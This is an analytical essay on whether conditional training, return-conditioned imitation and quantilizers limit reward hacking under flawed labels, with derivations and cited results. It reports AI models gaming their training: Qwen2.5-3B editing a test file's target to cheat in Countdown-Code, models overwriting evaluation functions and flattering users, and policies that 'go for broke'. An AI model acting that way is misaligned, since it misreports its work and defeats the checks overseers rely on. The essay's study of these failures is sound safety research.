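Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, argues that conditional training should be less vulnerable to a flawed rater than reinforcement learning is. A reinforcement learner that gathers its own experience keeps moving towards whatever scores well. Its rater has to judge behaviour that nobody anticipated, quickly and without human help, and the learner will probably find and exploit any exploitable mistake. A rater that labels a fixed dataset can work slowly and ask people for help, and it only has to judge the behaviour in the dataset.

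Dearnaley also argues that a policy seeking the highest possible rating may have to behave in ways not found in its training data. A model that has learned two categories, "good enough" and "not good enough", instead produces typical examples of whichever one it is given. He compares this to satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. He proposes turning the rater into a two-way classifier, using it to label a large dataset of the kind of behaviour we want, training a model on that dataset by ordinary prediction, and then requesting "good enough". He expects this model to do the same job as one trained by reinforcement learning, but more predictably.

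The delivery example supports a weaker version of this. With the flawed speed labels, a "good enough" mark of 6 gave better deliveries on average than the highest label. But a model that imitates this broader category still breaks 20 parcels in 50, twice the rate of a plain clone.

Lu and colleagues tested variants of Quark, and their results show how the protection trades off against improvement. These figures come from a separate set of prompts, and lower is better in both columns.

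| Variant | Prompts with a toxic continuation (per cent) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Quark | 3.5 | 12.7 |
| New text always comes from the original GPT-2 | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| Training on the best group only | 1.4 | 21.9 |

The second variant is closest to Dearnaley's recipe, because the model learns only from text that the original GPT-2 wrote. It stays fluent but remains about five times as likely to produce something toxic. Training only on the best group gives very good Perspective scores but makes the text less fluent and varied. Lu and colleagues also found that dividing the text into more groups lowered toxicity but made the language slightly worse. The width of the category therefore matters more than the use of categories itself, because the best of nine groups is narrower than the best of three, and asking for it is closer to asking for the highest rating.

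Luo and colleagues' results fit the argument in one respect. GPT-5-nano's scores for the GRPO model rose above those for the model trained on comments, while the two models' accuracy stayed about equal. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that their method avoids reward hacking. The result suggests that GRPO optimized for GPT-5-nano's scores in ways that didn't improve accuracy, but the GRPO model didn't become less accurate either, so the extra score was harmless in this test.

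The shrinking answers are evidence of a limit to Dearnaley's argument, which covers a fixed dataset but not a model that keeps training on its own latest output. The operator asked for answers that would earn a positive comment, not for the shortest ones. But if each round makes answers 5 per cent shorter, after 20 rounds they are 36 per cent of their original length. Repeated mild selection can change a model as much as one round of strong selection, even when every request names an ordinary category. Yet the comment-trained model got most of its improvement from training repeatedly on its own output, and Quark needed to do the same to get from 18.3 per cent down to 3.5.

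A fixed dataset also has to contain the behaviour we want. Dearnaley accepts that it isn't realistic to record enough of what a company founder thinks and does to train an automated founder this way. He suggests training AI advisers first and using them to collect the data. For tasks that people already do and record, his recipe looks sound if the rater's mistakes are few and scattered. It offers little protection if the rater consistently approves of something bad, as happened with the speed labels.

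### Describing the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting needs only a description of what is wrong with the data, whereas conditional training needs a rater that can tell good examples from bad. For example, a developer fine-tuning a model on code that often has security holes can put an instruction asking for insecure code in front of every example, train as usual, and leave the instruction out when the model is in use. The model learns to write insecure code mainly in response to that instruction, so it writes such code less often by default.

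The label works here even though it is the same on every example. A constant label gave the Decision Transformer no information, but a language model has already learned from pretraining what "insecure" means. The instruction therefore makes the bad behaviour likely before fine-tuning begins, which leaves less for fine-tuning to change.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) tested this explanation with a training signal that favoured answers that were both playful and brief. A model trained with prompts that asked for brevity became almost as playful as one trained with neutral prompts, but learned almost none of the brevity. Prompts that changed the original model's answers more tended to work better in training. However, if a prompt produced more of a trait than the training signal favoured, the model could end up with less of that trait than it started with.

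A model trained this way can still produce the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in ways unrelated to code. Training with a prompt that described a malicious, evil assistant prevented this, but telling the finished model "You are evil" easily brought the bad behaviour back. Prompts about writing code also brought it back to some extent, including "You write secure code", which a cautious user might well choose. Lu and colleagues suggest deleting the markers for toxic groups before releasing a model, but this is not possible when the marker is an ordinary English phrase.

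*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* applies a similar idea to text that the model writes during training. The model answers a prompt that discourages some misbehaviour, and the trainer then pairs the answer with a prompt that permits the misbehaviour. According to the abstract, this stopped models from learning to overfit the evaluation criteria, special-case code to pass incorrect tests, overwrite the functions that evaluate them, and flatter users. The abstract suggests that developers, who struggle to specify correct labels and rewards, may not need to do so.

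Developers need to know less than a rater does, because nobody has to find the bad examples or score how bad each one is. A general phrase about overfitting to the evaluation can even work better than a description of the exact trick. But developers have to suspect that the data or the reward favours some kind of misbehaviour, and be able to describe it in words that bring it out in the model. They also have to know which behaviour is bad, because swapping the two prompts trains the model to misbehave. The courier firm could put "you may throw the parcel" in front of all 100 recordings without checking which parcels the couriers threw, but somebody would first have to realise that couriers might throw them.

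## How hard does asking for a high return press on the reward?

Dearnaley's preference for "good enough" over "the best" assumes that a moderate request does less damage when the rater is wrong. In 2016 Jessica Taylor published a limit on that damage for an idealised agent she called a quantilizer. Return-conditioned imitation can turn a policy into a quantilizer, but only if outcomes don't depend on luck.

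### Sampling from the top fraction

A $q$-quantilizer ranks everything the demonstrators might do by the proxy, weighting each action by how often they take it. It then samples at random from the top fraction $q$, keeping the demonstrators' relative frequencies. With $q=1$, it is a clone of the demonstrators. As $q$ approaches zero, it settles on the highest-scoring action any demonstrator ever takes.

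Let $D(a)$ be the demonstrators' probability of behaviour $a$, and $Q(a)$ the quantilizer's. The behaviours in the top group have a total probability of $q$, so dividing each by $q$ makes them add up to 1. Everything else gets zero, and a behaviour on the boundary gets whatever is left over, which is never more than $D(a)/q$. So for every behaviour

$$Q(a)\le\frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Now let $c(a)$ be the harm that a behaviour does, which can be any quantity that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all behaviours gives

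$$\mathbb E_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\le\frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)=\frac{\mathbb E_D[c]}{q}$$

Expected harm therefore rises at most tenfold for the top 10 per cent and a hundredfold for the top 1 per cent, according to MIRI's *New paper*, the post announcing Taylor's result. Nobody has to know what $c$ is. If the recorded couriers injure someone once in 100,000 deliveries, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ does so at most once in 10,000, even if the person who wrote the proxy never thought about injuries. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, although nobody has inspected any particular apple.

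No agent that meets this guarantee for every possible harm can get a higher expected proxy score than a quantilizer. Suppose that only one behaviour $a$ causes a particular harm. To meet the guarantee for that harm, an agent can be at most $1/q$ times as likely to choose $a$ as the demonstrators were. The same limit applies to every other behaviour. An agent maximises its expected proxy score under these limits by making the highest-scoring behaviours as likely as the limits allow, which is what a quantilizer does.

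Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a version of the bound for true value. Let $U$ be the proxy, $V$ the true value, and $k$ the average amount by which the proxy overstates the value of what the demonstrators do. If the proxy never understates it, then

$$\mathbb E_Q[V]\ge\mathbb E_Q[U]-\frac{k}{q}$$

We can apply the bound to the 100 deliveries with the speed labels, which gave each of the 20 broken parcels a 9 instead of a 1. The average overstatement is 20 × 8 ÷ 100 = 1.6. For the top half of the deliveries, the average label is 7.2 and the guaranteed minimum is 7.2 − 1.6 ÷ 0.5 = 4. For the top fifth, the average label is 9 and the guaranteed minimum is 9 − 1.6 ÷ 0.2 = 1. These minimums equal the true averages from the earlier example because every overrated delivery passed the target. The bound isn't overly cautious, because a proxy's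 errors can fall where selection does the most damage.

The guarantee depends on an easily overlooked condition that the proxy never understates value. Suppose one courier in a hundred stops to help at an accident, another drives dangerously, and the label measures only speed. The two errors might cancel on average, making $k$ look like zero, but selecting for speed keeps the dangerous driver and drops the helpful one. If the proxy can understate value by a limited amount, Carey adds a penalty to the guarantee. If there is no limit on its errors in either direction, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

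### From a target to a quantilizer

Suppose somebody marks the recordings whose returns are in the top fraction $q$, and the policy receives the mark as its label. Let $I$ be 1 for a marked recording. According to the formula from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, an ideal policy asked for $I=1$ multiplies the demonstrators' probability of each action by the chance of passing after that action, divided by the chance of passing before it. For a whole trajectory $\tau$, with $h_t$ for the history at step $t$, these factors multiply. The environment's own probabilities are the same for both and cancel, which leaves

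$$\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}=\prod_t\frac{P_\mu(I=1\mid h_t,a_t)}{P_\mu(I=1\mid h_t)}$$

If outcomes are deterministic, each action determines the next history, so the chance of passing after action $a_t$ equals the chance of passing at the start of step $t+1$. Each numerator therefore cancels with the next denominator, leaving only the last numerator and the first denominator. The last numerator is 1 if the trajectory passes and 0 if it fails, and the first denominator is $q$. A passing trajectory is therefore exactly $1/q$ times as likely as before, which is the definition of a quantilizer.

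If a policy takes ordinary return labels, its operator can get the same effect by drawing each target at random from the returns of the top recordings. Li and colleagues drew targets from the top 10 per cent in their experiments with wrong rewards, so an ideal version of their Decision Transformer would have been a quantilizer with $q=0.1$. The Decision Transformers they trained often barely responded to the target, so they probably stayed closer to the demonstrators' behaviour than the ideal version would have.

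### Nats and ratios

The KL divergence gives another measure of optimisation pressure. For the top 10 per cent, every behaviour that the policy might choose has a density ratio of 10, so the average logarithm is ln 10, or 2.30 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). An alternative is best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ behaviours from a clone and keeps the one with the highest score. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites a bound on its divergence from Beirami and colleagues:

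$$\mathrm{KL}\le\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n=10$ this is 1.40 nats. A maximiser's divergence has no such limit. If it always chooses one behaviour that the demonstrators show with probability $p$, the divergence is $\ln(1/p)$, which grows without bound as $p$ shrinks and is infinite if they never show it.

Best-of-10 sampling has a lower value on this measure than taking the top 10 per cent, but both can make a rare behaviour up to ten times as likely. Under best-of-10, a behaviour with probability $p$ can be selected only if it is among the ten draws, which has probability at most $10p$. The value is lower because best-of-10 selects less strongly on average: in 35 per cent of cases, none of the ten draws is in the top tenth. Best-of-26 sampling has the same value as the top 10 per cent, 2.30 nats, but can make a rare behaviour up to 26 times as likely.

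A limit on the KL divergence alone therefore does little to limit the probability of rare disasters. If the demonstrators cause a disaster once in a billion episodes, a policy that causes it one time in ten and otherwise behaves exactly as they do has a divergence of only about 1.75 nats, even though its density ratio for the disaster is 100 million. Wahi makes the general point that distance from the starting policy can't be used to rank methods by vulnerability, since a small shift may lead straight to an exploit and a large one may lead to a region where the proxy is accurate.

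Drawing more candidates raises the limit on how far selection can shift the answers, and selecting on a bad proxy can shift them all the way to that limit. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-$N$ Inference-time Scaling* (2026) describes a toy problem in which an unsafe kind of answer makes up 1 per cent of candidates but can earn very high scores. Its share of the selected answers rose from 2.3 per cent with one draw to 99.96 per cent with 8,192.

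### Three ways to choose the target

Sam Marks's *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* distinguishes three ways of asking for a high return. The operator can choose a fixed value, choose a percentile of the returns seen so far, or draw targets at random with weights that grow exponentially with the return.

They differ most in how they treat a rare, very high label. Suppose one courier in a million taps "delivered" before leaving the depot, and that delivery gets a speed label of 30.

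| Choice of target | How often the policy taps before leaving |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 6 | Never |
| Fixed at 30 | Always |
| Top 10 per cent | 1 delivery in 100,000 |
| Weighted by $e^{\text{label}}$ | 99.98 per cent of deliveries |

With a fixed target, the density ratio is one divided by the share of recordings that earned that return, so to calculate it, the operator needs to know how common that return is. Marks compares an agent with an unchanging target to a satisficer. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) group decision transformers with quantilizers as agents that don't maximise. There are usually many ways to hit a target. Dima and colleagues design agents that choose among them using additional safety criteria, whereas an ideal return-conditioned policy chooses each in proportion to how often the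 demonstrators used it.

Marks is most hopeful about the percentile and most worried about the exponential weighting, which is closest to ordinary optimisation. In fact it gives the same policy as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the method that maximises expected return minus a constant $\beta$ times the divergence from the demonstrators. To prove this, write $R(\tau)$ for the return and define the weighted distribution

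$$p^*(\tau)=\frac{\mu(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}}{K},\qquad K=\mathbb E_\mu\big[e^{R(\tau)/\beta}\big]$$

For any other distribution $p$, writing out the divergence from $p^*$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\mu)-\frac{\mathbb E_p[R]}{\beta}+\ln K$$

Multiplying by $-\beta$ and rearranging, we get

$$\mathbb E_p[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\mu)=\beta\ln K-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

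The reinforcement learner maximises the left side. On the right, $\beta\ln K$ does not depend on $p$, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The maximum is therefore at $p=p^*$, the distribution that Kumar and colleagues derived. An operator can sample from it without reinforcement learning by drawing exponentially weighted targets and conditioning the policy on them.

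### What is special to conditioning

If conditioning and reinforcement learning can arrive at the same policy, supervised training can't be what limits the pressure. The percentile does that, and a reinforcement learner can use a percentile too. Give it a reward of 1 for a trajectory in the top fraction $q$ and 0 for any other. By the formula for $p^*$, a passing trajectory then becomes likelier by a factor of

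$$\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{q\,e^{1/\beta}+1-q}$$

This is always less than $1/q$ and approaches it as the penalty weakens. A reinforcement learner that solved this problem exactly would stay within Taylor's bound even with almost no penalty, because it gains nothing by passing by a wider margin.

Conditioning still has practical advantages. The operator can lower the target return after training, while a reinforcement learner would need more training. Training also never rewards the policy for outperforming the recordings, so an unexpectedly effective optimiser only makes the imitation more accurate.

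### After bad luck

The cancellation in the proof requires each action to determine what happens next. A commenter on Marks's post points out that with exponential weighting, the policy effectively acts as if random outcomes will be favorable. Using a percentile has the same effect. The following numbers come from an illustrative calculation, not a published result.

Suppose a courier gets two chances to cut across a busy road. The recorded couriers try it with probability 0.01 each time. An attempt succeeds half the time, which gives a return of 1 and ends the episode. After a failed attempt, the courier is back at the kerb, and the second chance follows. Every other outcome gives a return of 0. The chance of a return of 1 is

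$$0.005+0.995\times0.005=0.009975$$

so $1/q$ is about 100, and Taylor's bound would let nothing become more than about 100 times likelier.

Suppose an operator asks an ideal policy for a return of 1. Trying the road at the first chance raises the probability of that return from 0.009975 to 0.5025, a factor of about 50, so the policy tries with probability 0.504. Half of these attempts fail. After a failure, the only way to get a return of 1 is to try again, so the policy always does. The probability that it fails once and then tries again is therefore 0.504 × 0.5 = 0.252, compared with 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.00005 for the recorded couriers. The policy is about 5,000 times as likely to make this second attempt, so if most accidents happen on these second attempts, the bound is wrong by a factor of 50.

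In the product formula, the numerator at the first step is 0.5025, but after the failure the next denominator is only 0.005. The two no longer cancel, and a factor of about 100 remains because the policy is still being asked for a return that has become unlikely. Another comment on Marks's post warns that a policy in this position, behind its target, may "go for broke" and turn to reward hacking to catch up.

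This also weakens the case for auditing the recordings that pass the target. Only one in 400 of those recordings contains a second attempt after a failed one, yet the policy makes such an attempt in one episode in four. The relabelling that Paster and colleagues proposed addresses the cause by giving lucky and unlucky attempts the same label. An operator could instead lower the target after bad luck, for example by asking at each step for the top tenth of what the demonstrators achieved from there. Each decision could then make an action at most ten times as likely as it was among the demonstrators, but these factors multiply over several decisions.

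### Many choices and many rounds

The robots that Amin and colleagues trained select one action at a time, because each recorded action is labelled positive or negative by itself. If 40 per cent of the actions in every situation are positive, asking for a positive action makes any given action at most 2.5 times as likely. These increases multiply, so over ten decisions a particular sequence can become about 9,500 times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

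How much this matters depends on the harm. If a courier firm selects every delivery from its top tenth, and the harm is the number of broken parcels, the expected total still rises at most tenfold. But if an ambulance gets stuck only when three couriers independently block the same street, selection can make each courier ten times more likely to block it, which makes the ambulance a thousand times more likely to get stuck.

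Retraining multiplies the pressure in a similar way. To outperform the demonstrators, Marks suggests letting the policy act, adding its episodes to the training data, and asking for a high percentile again. If each round imitates the top 10 per cent of the previous round's output, a behaviour can become up to ten times more likely each round. After six rounds it can be a million times more likely (13.8 nats), the same limit as selecting the top millionth of the original behaviour at once. A fixed target doesn't accumulate pressure like this, because selection stops once the policy reliably earns the target value.

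Marks proposes keeping a fixed share of the original human recordings in the data, perhaps half. A calculation shows how much that helps. Let $r_k$ be the density ratio of a rare, top-ranked behaviour after $k$ rounds, and $m$ the share of original recordings. Then

$$r_{k+1}=\frac{m+(1-m)\,r_k}{q}$$

for as long as the behaviour makes up less than a fraction $q$ of the data. With $q=0.1$ and half the data original, a ratio of 10 after the first round becomes 55, then 280, and reaches about 35,000 after six. Growth is slower than before but doesn't stop. It stops only if $m$ is greater than $1-q$. With 95 per cent original recordings the ratio never exceeds 19, but then the policy can hardly improve on the demonstrators either.

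In the comments under Marks's post, Marks and a commenter discuss how quickly a policy would adopt a newly discovered hack. The commenter imagines a policy that typically earns rewards around 100 and then finds a hack worth 10,000. The commenter expects one such episode to change what the network treats as a top return, so that its behaviour changes at once. Marks replies that the program calculates the percentile from a stored memory of episodes, and that training only makes the policy resemble the episodes that meet the target. If the memory holds 10,000 episodes and the target is the top 5 per cent, the hack is one of 500 episodes that qualify, so the policy should use it about once in 500 attempts.

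That is right for an ideal policy after one round. But if new episodes replace the whole memory before each retraining, the share of episodes with the hack rises from 0.2 per cent to 4 per cent and then to 80 per cent. People would have two rounds to notice the hack while it was still uncommon. They would have longer if the memory changed more slowly.

### Above the data

No version of the bound covers a target above every recorded return. The share of recordings that reach it is zero, so $1/q$ is infinite, and the policy's behavior depends on how the network extrapolates. Carey proves that if a strategy gives any probability to something the demonstrators never do, its worst-case performance has no lower limit. The bound doesn't cover the Atari targets that Chen and colleagues used, which were up to five times the best recorded return. A target set at a percentile of the recorded returns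 starts the episode within range, though subtracting negative rewards along the way can still push the remaining target out of range.

Carey's result is also a problem for continuous actions, because a policy that outputs one exact movement will almost always output one that nobody recorded. Networks trained on squared error, like the Decision Transformers for simulated robots, output an average of the recorded actions. If half the recorded drivers pass a tree on the left and half on the right, the average action steers the car into the tree. Such a policy can depart from the demonstrators' behaviour even when the target return is modest. Sampling from a learned distribution of movements avoids this failure if the network has learned the distribution well.

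### Is the protection worth its price?

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn doubts that quantilizing gains much over plain imitation. Reaching further into the tail makes a policy both more powerful and more dangerous. A language model asked for ever better research plans might imitate increasingly capable people, and eventually a deceptive AI pretending to be a person. If the operator has to sample repeatedly, the gain is also small for the computing power used, since finding something in the top 1 per cent takes about 100 draws and yields 4.6 nats. Jermyn suspects that the computing power would be better used to train a bigger model for longer.

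One commenter answers that quantilizers aren't meant to be safer than imitation, only safer than maximisers when the demonstrations are safe and the task needs little filtering. This seems right, since a tenfold increase in a one-in-a-billion risk may be worth accepting for better performance, and a maximiser puts no comparable limit on the increase. Return labels also remove most of the need for repeated sampling, because the policy learns to produce an episode in the top tenth at the first attempt. Marks makes this point in reply to Jermyn, but grants that most internet text has no reward labels. The scoring programs used in conditional training can add these labels, but they also introduce mistakes.

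The same commenter considers the base distribution a more serious weakness, and *Embedded Agency* also asks where a trusted one would come from. Taylor's bound is a multiple of the harm already present in the base distribution. In practice, that distribution is a network's imitation of the demonstrators, and the network may do strange things that none of them did. If it does so once in 1,000 episodes, selecting the top tenth can raise that to once in 100, however careful the demonstrators were.

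Another objection treats a quantilizer as a maximiser that can only send a short message. If we list random strategies from the base distribution, one from the top $q = 2^{-n}$ should appear within roughly the first $2^n$. Its position in the list takes about $n$ bits to specify, so a maximiser limited to about $n$ bits of output can score as well as the quantilizer. If short strategies are common in the base distribution, the quantilizer can also match the limited maximiser, up to a constant. On this view, a small $q$ is only a limit on output, and people already doubted that such limits would make a powerful AI safe.

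The comparison helps in judging power. The top tenth corresponds to 3.3 bits, and the top millionth to about 20, which is less than three characters of ordinary text. But the comparison covers only scores, and equal scores don't mean equal harm. The reverse direction needs a base distribution in which any short program is fairly likely. In a distribution of recorded human behaviour, the probability of a short, disastrous command may be far below $2^{-n}$. The quantilizer would then hardly ever choose that command, while the maximiser would send it if it scored best.

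Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects satisficers and quantilizers to lose significant performance, because they restrict planning and execution everywhere and not only where the reward is wrong. It acknowledges the intuition behind them, that reward hacking takes more optimisation pressure to discover than the desired behaviour does, but doesn't expect them to be worth the loss. LessWrong's *Quantilization* similarly describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

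How much is lost depends on what the demonstrators can do. If their returns follow a normal distribution, a quantilizer's average return is easy to calculate.

| Fraction selected | Limit on the rise in harm | KL divergence (nats) | Average return above the demonstrators' mean (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 10 times | 2.30 | 1.75 |
| Top hundredth | 100 times | 4.61 | 2.67 |
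| Top millionth | 1,000,000 times | 13.8 | 4.95 |

Moving from the top tenth to the top millionth allows 100,000 times as much harm for less than three times the improvement. So for work that the best tenth of demonstrators do well enough, such as delivering parcels, a moderate target gives up little. DeepMind's judgement is more persuasive for tasks where developers want results that few or no people have achieved, because the bound on harm is then very loose or missing. But that judgement is a forecast, and the same document says that most methods of limited optimisation haven't been tested in frontier systems.

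Optimising a reward too hard can also do harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in its model, that a sufficiently capable maximiser of a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about true value. Under weak enough optimisation, some proxies with far less information still improve on present performance. An operator can't learn from the proof which proxies those are or how weak the optimisation must be.

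*Embedded Agency* calls $q$ a knob that seems to improve performance "until (possibly sudden) failure". The couriers' average speed label keeps rising as the selection narrows to the top fifth, but the average true value is higher at the top half, so an operator who watched only the labels would keep turning the knob.

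## Does conditioning on a flawed label still select its flaws?

A trajectory can have a high label because the behaviour was good or because the label is too high. An operator who asks for high labels therefore gets more good behaviour and more overrated behaviour. The balance depends on how common large errors are compared with large true values, and on whether the recordings contain the behaviour that the labels overrate.

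### How much of a high label is error

Let $U$ be the label of a trajectory, $V$ its true value and $X$ the error, so that $U=V+X$. Suppose that $V$ and $X$ are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A footnote in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post that later grew into a conference paper, gives the average true value behind a label of $t$:

$$\mathbb E[V\mid U=t]=t\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(U,V)}{\operatorname{Var}(U)}$$

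The covariance between the true value and the label is 1, and the label's variance is 2, so a label of 3 predicts a true value of 1.5 and an error of 1.5. A true value of 3 with no error would give the same label, but the even split is about nine times as likely because it doesn't require either number to be very unusual. If the errors had twice the standard deviation, the same label would predict a true value of only 0.6.

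The true value averages 1.5 whatever caused the labelling error, but the cause affects whether the operator notices the shortfall. If a rater entered the wrong score by accident, new episodes of the same behaviour will get labels of about 1.5 on average, visibly below the target of 3. If the behaviour itself causes the error, as it did when couriers threw parcels and got a high score for speed, new episodes will score 3 again and the policy will seem to have hit its target.

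This is a mild form of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The operator gets half the labeled value, but requesting a higher label still raises the expected true value. For example, a label of 6 predicts a true value of 3.

### Rare, enormous errors

That reassuring result depends on the normal distribution, which almost never produces extreme values. Many real quantities have heavier tails, which means they produce extreme values more often. The next table gives an illustrative calculation comparing the normal error with one that is never negative and exceeds $x$ with probability $1/(1+x)^3$. The second error has a smaller variance, 0.75 instead of 1. The true value follows the same normal distribution in both columns.

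| Label of at least | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

With the heavy-tailed error, selecting for slightly higher labels improves the true value, but the gain disappears as the threshold rises further. The chance that the error exceeds 10 is 1 in 1,331, while the chance that the true value does is less than 1 in $10^{22}$. Nearly every label above 10 therefore belongs to an ordinary trajectory with a huge error. The best threshold in the table is 2, which about 9.5 per cent of trajectories reach, compared with about 0.08 per cent for a threshold of 10.

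Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this happens whenever four conditions hold. The true value and the error are independent, and the true value has a finite mean. The error is subexponential, which roughly means that when two such errors have a very large sum, one of them is nearly always responsible for it. Finally, the tail of the true value must be lighter by more than a factor of $t$, so that for some $p>1$

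$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{t^p\,P(V>t)}{P(X>t)}=0$$

Then $\mathbb E[V\mid U\ge t]$ tends to $\mathbb E[V]$ as the threshold rises, and the policy ends up no better than a clone.

Conversely, they prove that if $P(X>t+1)/P(X>t)$ tends to zero, as it does for normal errors, and the true value has a finite mean and no upper limit, then $\mathbb E[V\mid U\ge t]$ grows without limit. Some errors meet neither theorem's conditions. For example, if $P(X>t)$ falls by the same factor with each unit increase in $t$, the tail is too heavy for the second theorem and too light for the first.

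Kwa and his co-authors call the bad case catastrophic. A commenter on the earlier post objected that being no better than before is hardly a catastrophe. One of the post's authors replied that independence rules out anything worse, but that a safety technique has still failed if it adds nothing to the original model. This defence seems fair when a developer relies on the labels to remove bad behaviour from a model that already has it.

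Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same weakness. Kwa and colleagues show that if the labels are heavy-tailed, some policy can have an arbitrarily high average label and still diverge arbitrarily little from the original policy. It behaves normally almost all the time and very occasionally does something with an enormous label.

They suggest a bounded reward as one way to prevent this. Compressing the labels into a smaller range doesn't help if an operator asks for a percentile, because percentiles depend only on the labels' order. Capping the labels does help, because an operator can no longer ask for anything above the cap, but it can also remove real information. For example, capping a trading system's profits removes its incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

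### Are real errors like this?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models for language. Scores from the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, looked approximately normal across 16,000 texts written by a chat model. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores and found no scores large enough to cause the problem. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and they measured the tail of the score, which is only indirect evidence about the tail of the error.

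If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, selecting harder should keep improving true value. But Gao and colleagues found that optimising too hard against small reward models made the results worse. Kwa and colleagues, who discuss this work, think the errors and true value are probably dependent.

Errors that depend on the true value can do damage even when they look harmless. In their example, the true value is normal with variance 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the value lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The label is right on average at every level of true value, and exact for the best trajectories. But a very high label comes far more often from a mediocre trajectory with a large error than from an excellent one, so the average true value tends to zero as the threshold rises. If the error had a standard deviation of 2 everywhere, the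 average would rise without limit, so making the labels more accurate for excellent behaviour has removed the benefit of selecting by them.

A reviewer of the earlier post thinks independent errors are implausible in the cases people worry about most. Smiling faces are a good sign of happy people in an ordinary world, but not in a world full of manufactured smiling faces. The label stops measuring happiness there because behaviour has moved somewhere the designers didn't have in mind, not because of random noise. The speed labels had this kind of error, since all their mistakes were on broken parcels. Asking for the highest speed label gave a lower true value than cloning, which can't happen when errors are independent.

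### Ten exploits in a thousand recordings

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 recorded trajectories exploit a bug in the scoring program and receive a label of 100, though their true value is 0. The other 990 attempt the task without exploiting the bug and have correct labels, spread evenly from 1 to 90. An ideal policy then behaves as follows.

| What the operator asks for | Exploits (per cent) | Average label | Average true value |
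|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (cloning) | 1 | 46 | 45 |
| The top 20 per cent | 5 | 83 | 78 |
| The top 10 per cent | 10 | 88 | 78 |
| The top 2 per cent | 50 | 95 | 45 |
| A label of 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| A label of 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

Every exploit scores above every percentile cutoff, so the policy uses the bug as often as the $1/q$ bound allows. Going from the top 20 per cent to the top 10 per cent doubles the exploits and does not increase true value. By the top 2 per cent, the policy is no better than cloning, although the average label is higher than at any looser cutoff.

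The last row gives the best result, but the operator has to know that 90 is the highest score earned without the bug. In this example, the gap between 90 and 100 is a clue, and watching ten recordings would confirm it. If the bug instead added 30 points to the walker's real score, recordings with and without the exploit would be mixed together at most score levels, and no single target would avoid all the exploits.

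If the ten exploits are removed from the data, exact conditioning never uses the bug, whichever recorded label the operator asks for, because it can only change the proportions of trajectories that the demonstrators produced. This is the clearest advantage of return-conditioned imitation over reward maximisation. A maximiser that tries new behaviour may find the bug and will then use it, because it scores 100 rather than 90. Return-conditioned imitation loses this protection if the operator still asks for 100, which is now higher than any label left in the data.

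Maximisers do sometimes find such bugs without being shown them. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave language models an arithmetic puzzle in which they had to combine numbers to reach a target. Each model wrote its answer in one file and could also edit the file that tested the answer. Reinforcement learning rewarded passing the test, whether or not the answer was right. Two of the eight models trained directly in this way learned to cheat. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, changed the target to match a sum it could do, and ended up cheating on about 60 per cent of puzzles. The other six got better at the puzzle instead.

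### Quantilizers against maximisers

Ryan Carey tested whether selecting good demonstrations avoids this kind of cheating. He built three tasks in which a proxy differed from the true score, collected human demonstrations, and trained networks to imitate those with the highest proxy scores. He compared these networks, called quantilizers, with plain imitation and with reinforcement learning on the proxy.

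| Task | Recordings | Proxy | True score | What the maximiser did | Best method by true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car (drive out of a valley) | 901 | How far right the car is | Fewest steps to the finish | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Imitation |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time upright plus distance | Leaned forward and fell over | Quantilizer, top 1 per cent |
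| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Imitation |

The quantilizers had a higher true score than the maximiser in all three tasks. On the hopper, the quantilizer using the top 1 per cent clearly beat plain imitation, but those using larger fractions improved on it little. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too generous, since imitation was one of the baselines.

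These results don't follow the theory closely. Taylor's guarantee requires a proxy that never understates true value, and only the pinball task meets that condition. The hopper task doesn't, but Carey notes that people who leaned further forward also tended to do better, so selecting for lean also selected good demonstrations. In pinball, the game score showed no clear trend as the fraction changed. The quantilizers weren't noticeably better at the proxy, so the task provides little evidence about what happens when selection works. A shortage of data may be part of the reason, since the top 1 per cent of 380 recordings is about four games.

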